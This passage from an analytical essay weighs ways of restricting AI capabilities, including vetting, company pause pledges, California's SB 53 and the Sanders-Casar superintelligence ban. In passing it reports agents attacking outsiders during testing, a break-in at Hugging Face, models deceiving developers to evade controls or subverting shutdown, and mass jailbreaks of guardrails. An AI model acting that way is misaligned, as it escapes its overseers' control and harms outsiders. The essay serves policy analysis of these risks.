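The other part is about intelligence. A system that can choose actions can also choose what to compute next, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run, and each of those choices can improve its work. If Gwern is right, a tool is slower than an agent and eventually less intelligent too.

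The economic half has held up well. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 companies released agents at a sharply increasing rate and the agents became more autonomous. They also report that in early 2026 OpenClaw and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. People adopted OpenClaw despite its broad permissions.

The evidence that training models to act makes them more capable is mixed. Reinforcement learning on tasks that models carry out step by step has brought large gains, and Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill partly to training in autonomous behaviour. However, these agents started as models trained to predict text, a passive form of training, and a good part of the recent gains came from giving models more time to think.

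Bengio and colleagues also found that doubts about reliability and security still keep organisations from adopting agents. The spread of agents therefore shows what companies choose when almost nothing stops them, and is poor evidence that rules could not change that choice. A bank that had to pay for every mistake its agent made might well keep the approvals.

### What restriction costs

The most obvious drawback of these limits is lost usefulness. Unlearning makes a model safer but removes some good uses of the same knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues expect that safe design will always involve some trade-off of this kind. For instance, agents under PORTICO's temporary permissions finished fewer coding tasks than agents with a fixed allowlist.

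Filtering is also expensive when biologists, programmers and the public each need a different set of capabilities removed, because the developer has to pretrain several models. Removable modules like the ones Roland and colleagues tested would avoid most of that training, but the developer would then have to guard a copy of the full model.

Defenders also lose skills they need. Finding a security hole takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, so a public model that cannot find holes is less useful to a hospital's IT department. Attackers may not face the same limit for long. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, after which an attacker can download roughly the skill that a careful developer withheld.

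This weakens the case for restricting capabilities to prevent misuse much more than the case for restricting them to prevent loss of control. If the worry is that a company's own agent might break out of the company's network, it helps that the agent is bad at hacking, even if others have published models that are good at it. The exception is when the agent can download one of those models.

Other developers' agents still endanger everyone, though. In an invented example, five leading developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of a serious loss of control, so the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 0.5% by restricting its systems, that chance falls only to 8.2%. If all five do so, it falls to 2.5%. The careful developer bears all the drawbacks of its restrictions but gets only a small part of the benefit, and if it loses customers to the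 other four, the overall chance could even rise.

*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to work on safety and security, and that it cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

### Could restriction make the danger arrive all at once?

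Some people object that chips still get cheaper and methods still improve while a capability is restricted. When the restriction ends, developers can then make in one jump the progress that would otherwise have come in steps. People call this stored-up progress an overhang. Sam Altman of OpenAI used a version of the argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), where he preferred an earlier start and slower progress after that, partly because there would be less unused computing power.

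If the computing power that developers can afford grows fourfold each year, then as soon as a three-year pause on larger models ends, they could train one 64 times larger than the pause allowed. Society would have had no practice with the models in between.

Something similar can happen to a single skill. As Marosi and Antal's filtered models improved, they needed less and less training to catch up, so a developer who withheld hacking skill for two years might see it return very quickly.

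The best reply is that the size of the jump depends on how the restriction ends. Regulators could avoid the 64-fold jump by raising a limit in steps and waiting after each one. A pause would probably also slow the growth in computing power, since companies would buy fewer chips if they weren't allowed to use them for larger models. It would also be useful if people used the time to improve monitoring or repair software. The objection has little historical support either. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had caught up quickly after a pause and found no good example, though few technologies can take advantage of better equipment as fast as software can take advantage of better chips.

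The reply is weaker when the restriction covers only tools and permissions. The model's skills keep growing under such a limit, and one administrator can lift it in an afternoon. The limit also does nothing to stop someone who steals the model, or a rival who never agreed to proceed in steps.

### Release to vetted users

A developer can offer a capability only to people it has checked, rather than withholding it from everyone or releasing it publicly. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI does it with its models for approved security researchers. The developer verifies who the customers are and why they want the capability, relaxes the model's refusals for them, and keeps records of what they do. Everyone else gets a version with stricter safeguards.

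This offsets part of the harm to defenders by giving them a head start. If open-weight models catch up in three months, a team that repairs 100 flaws a week could fix about 1,300 before attackers have a comparable tool. If catching up takes twelve months, the team could fix about 5,200.

The method has gaps. Large companies pass such checks easily, while a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may not know that the programme exists. Malicious users can gain access to approved accounts. If the public version has the same capability and relies on refusals to block it, people will get around them. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition that produced more than 60,000 working exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI products.

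Vetting also does very little to prevent loss of control. In the summer of 2026, agents attacked outsiders while OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute were testing them. These organizations would pass vetting as easily as anyone.

### Company promises

Companies can choose to make restriction the default, and some have promised to stop if development goes too far. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists some of these promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would halt development that went beyond what they could operate safely, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if its safeguards fell behind. The senator's office, which wants a law, says none of them has taken meaningful steps to back this up. OpenAI's September pause came after that statement,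 so the criticism is now a little unfair to OpenAI. Still, each company judges for itself whether it has reached the point where it should stop, and it can rewrite its promise.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that he warned a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

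OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would show that they had sufficient safeguards before building anything stronger, and the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A News reports that OpenAI wants to base common benchmarks partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

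Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it covers only part of Aguirre's scheme. A chatbot without tools and an agent with administrator access can run on the same model and have the same perplexity. The proposal is also voluntary and depends on OpenAI's rivals accepting a limit that OpenAI helped to design.

### What the laws would restrict

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of AI models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. The law does not restrict any capability, so a company could comply by writing a permissive framework and following it.

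As Stix and colleagues note, loss of control is among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. But under the statute it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the break-in at Hugging Face did not. That incident might have qualified under another category, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

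Industry groups objected to SB 53 mainly because they did not want different rules in every state, though Anthropic supported the bill. Others considered it weak compared with SB 1047, the 2024 bill that California's governor vetoed, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. A federal bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also focuses on assessment and would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are.

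The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would restrict capabilities directly by banning anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. The Act defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

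The definition has already changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's outline of 3 September, had included systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the text names six of these, and a system that displays even one would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, including inside a company. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe these:

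- the capacity to automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

This is a blocklist, and a fairly good one for loss of control, since most of the entries are abilities that would help a system escape. Elsewhere the bill restricts by default. Work on advanced AI would stop at once, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Stan reports that the sponsors' summary defines advanced AI as systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train. Once work resumed, a company would need a charter, and Roll Call reports that it would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release. Under the outline, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous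 capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. An official who ordered this today would have trouble confirming that it had worked, because capabilities that have been removed can easily return.

The threshold would count a very large protein model as advanced AI but might miss an agent built from several smaller models. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would cover every leading model now in development.

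Reason objects that the ban punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that it would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research, and the ban lists both abilities. The objection about scope is strong, because any chatbot that can write a liar's dialogue arguably has the capacity to deceive. A court would therefore have to decide whether a system "displays" a trait if it can act that way or only if it tends to. The objection about punishing potential is weaker, because a law that applied only after a strict loss of control would come too late.

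Reason adds that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, though Casar presents it as a main target. It also notes that the criminal penalties, of up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Some critics who share the sponsors' fears also think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but opposes a permanent ban that applies to only one country. He was writing about the bill's outline, and the version introduced would require the government to seek international agreements. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". But some current employees of leading AI companies back the bill,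 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The conservative Townhall commentary *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) argues that the rogue-AI incidents resulted largely from human choices. That is true of the missing safeguards and open connections, but less true of the attacks, since different models in the same position behaved very differently.

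The bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive it in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump could veto the bill. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support.
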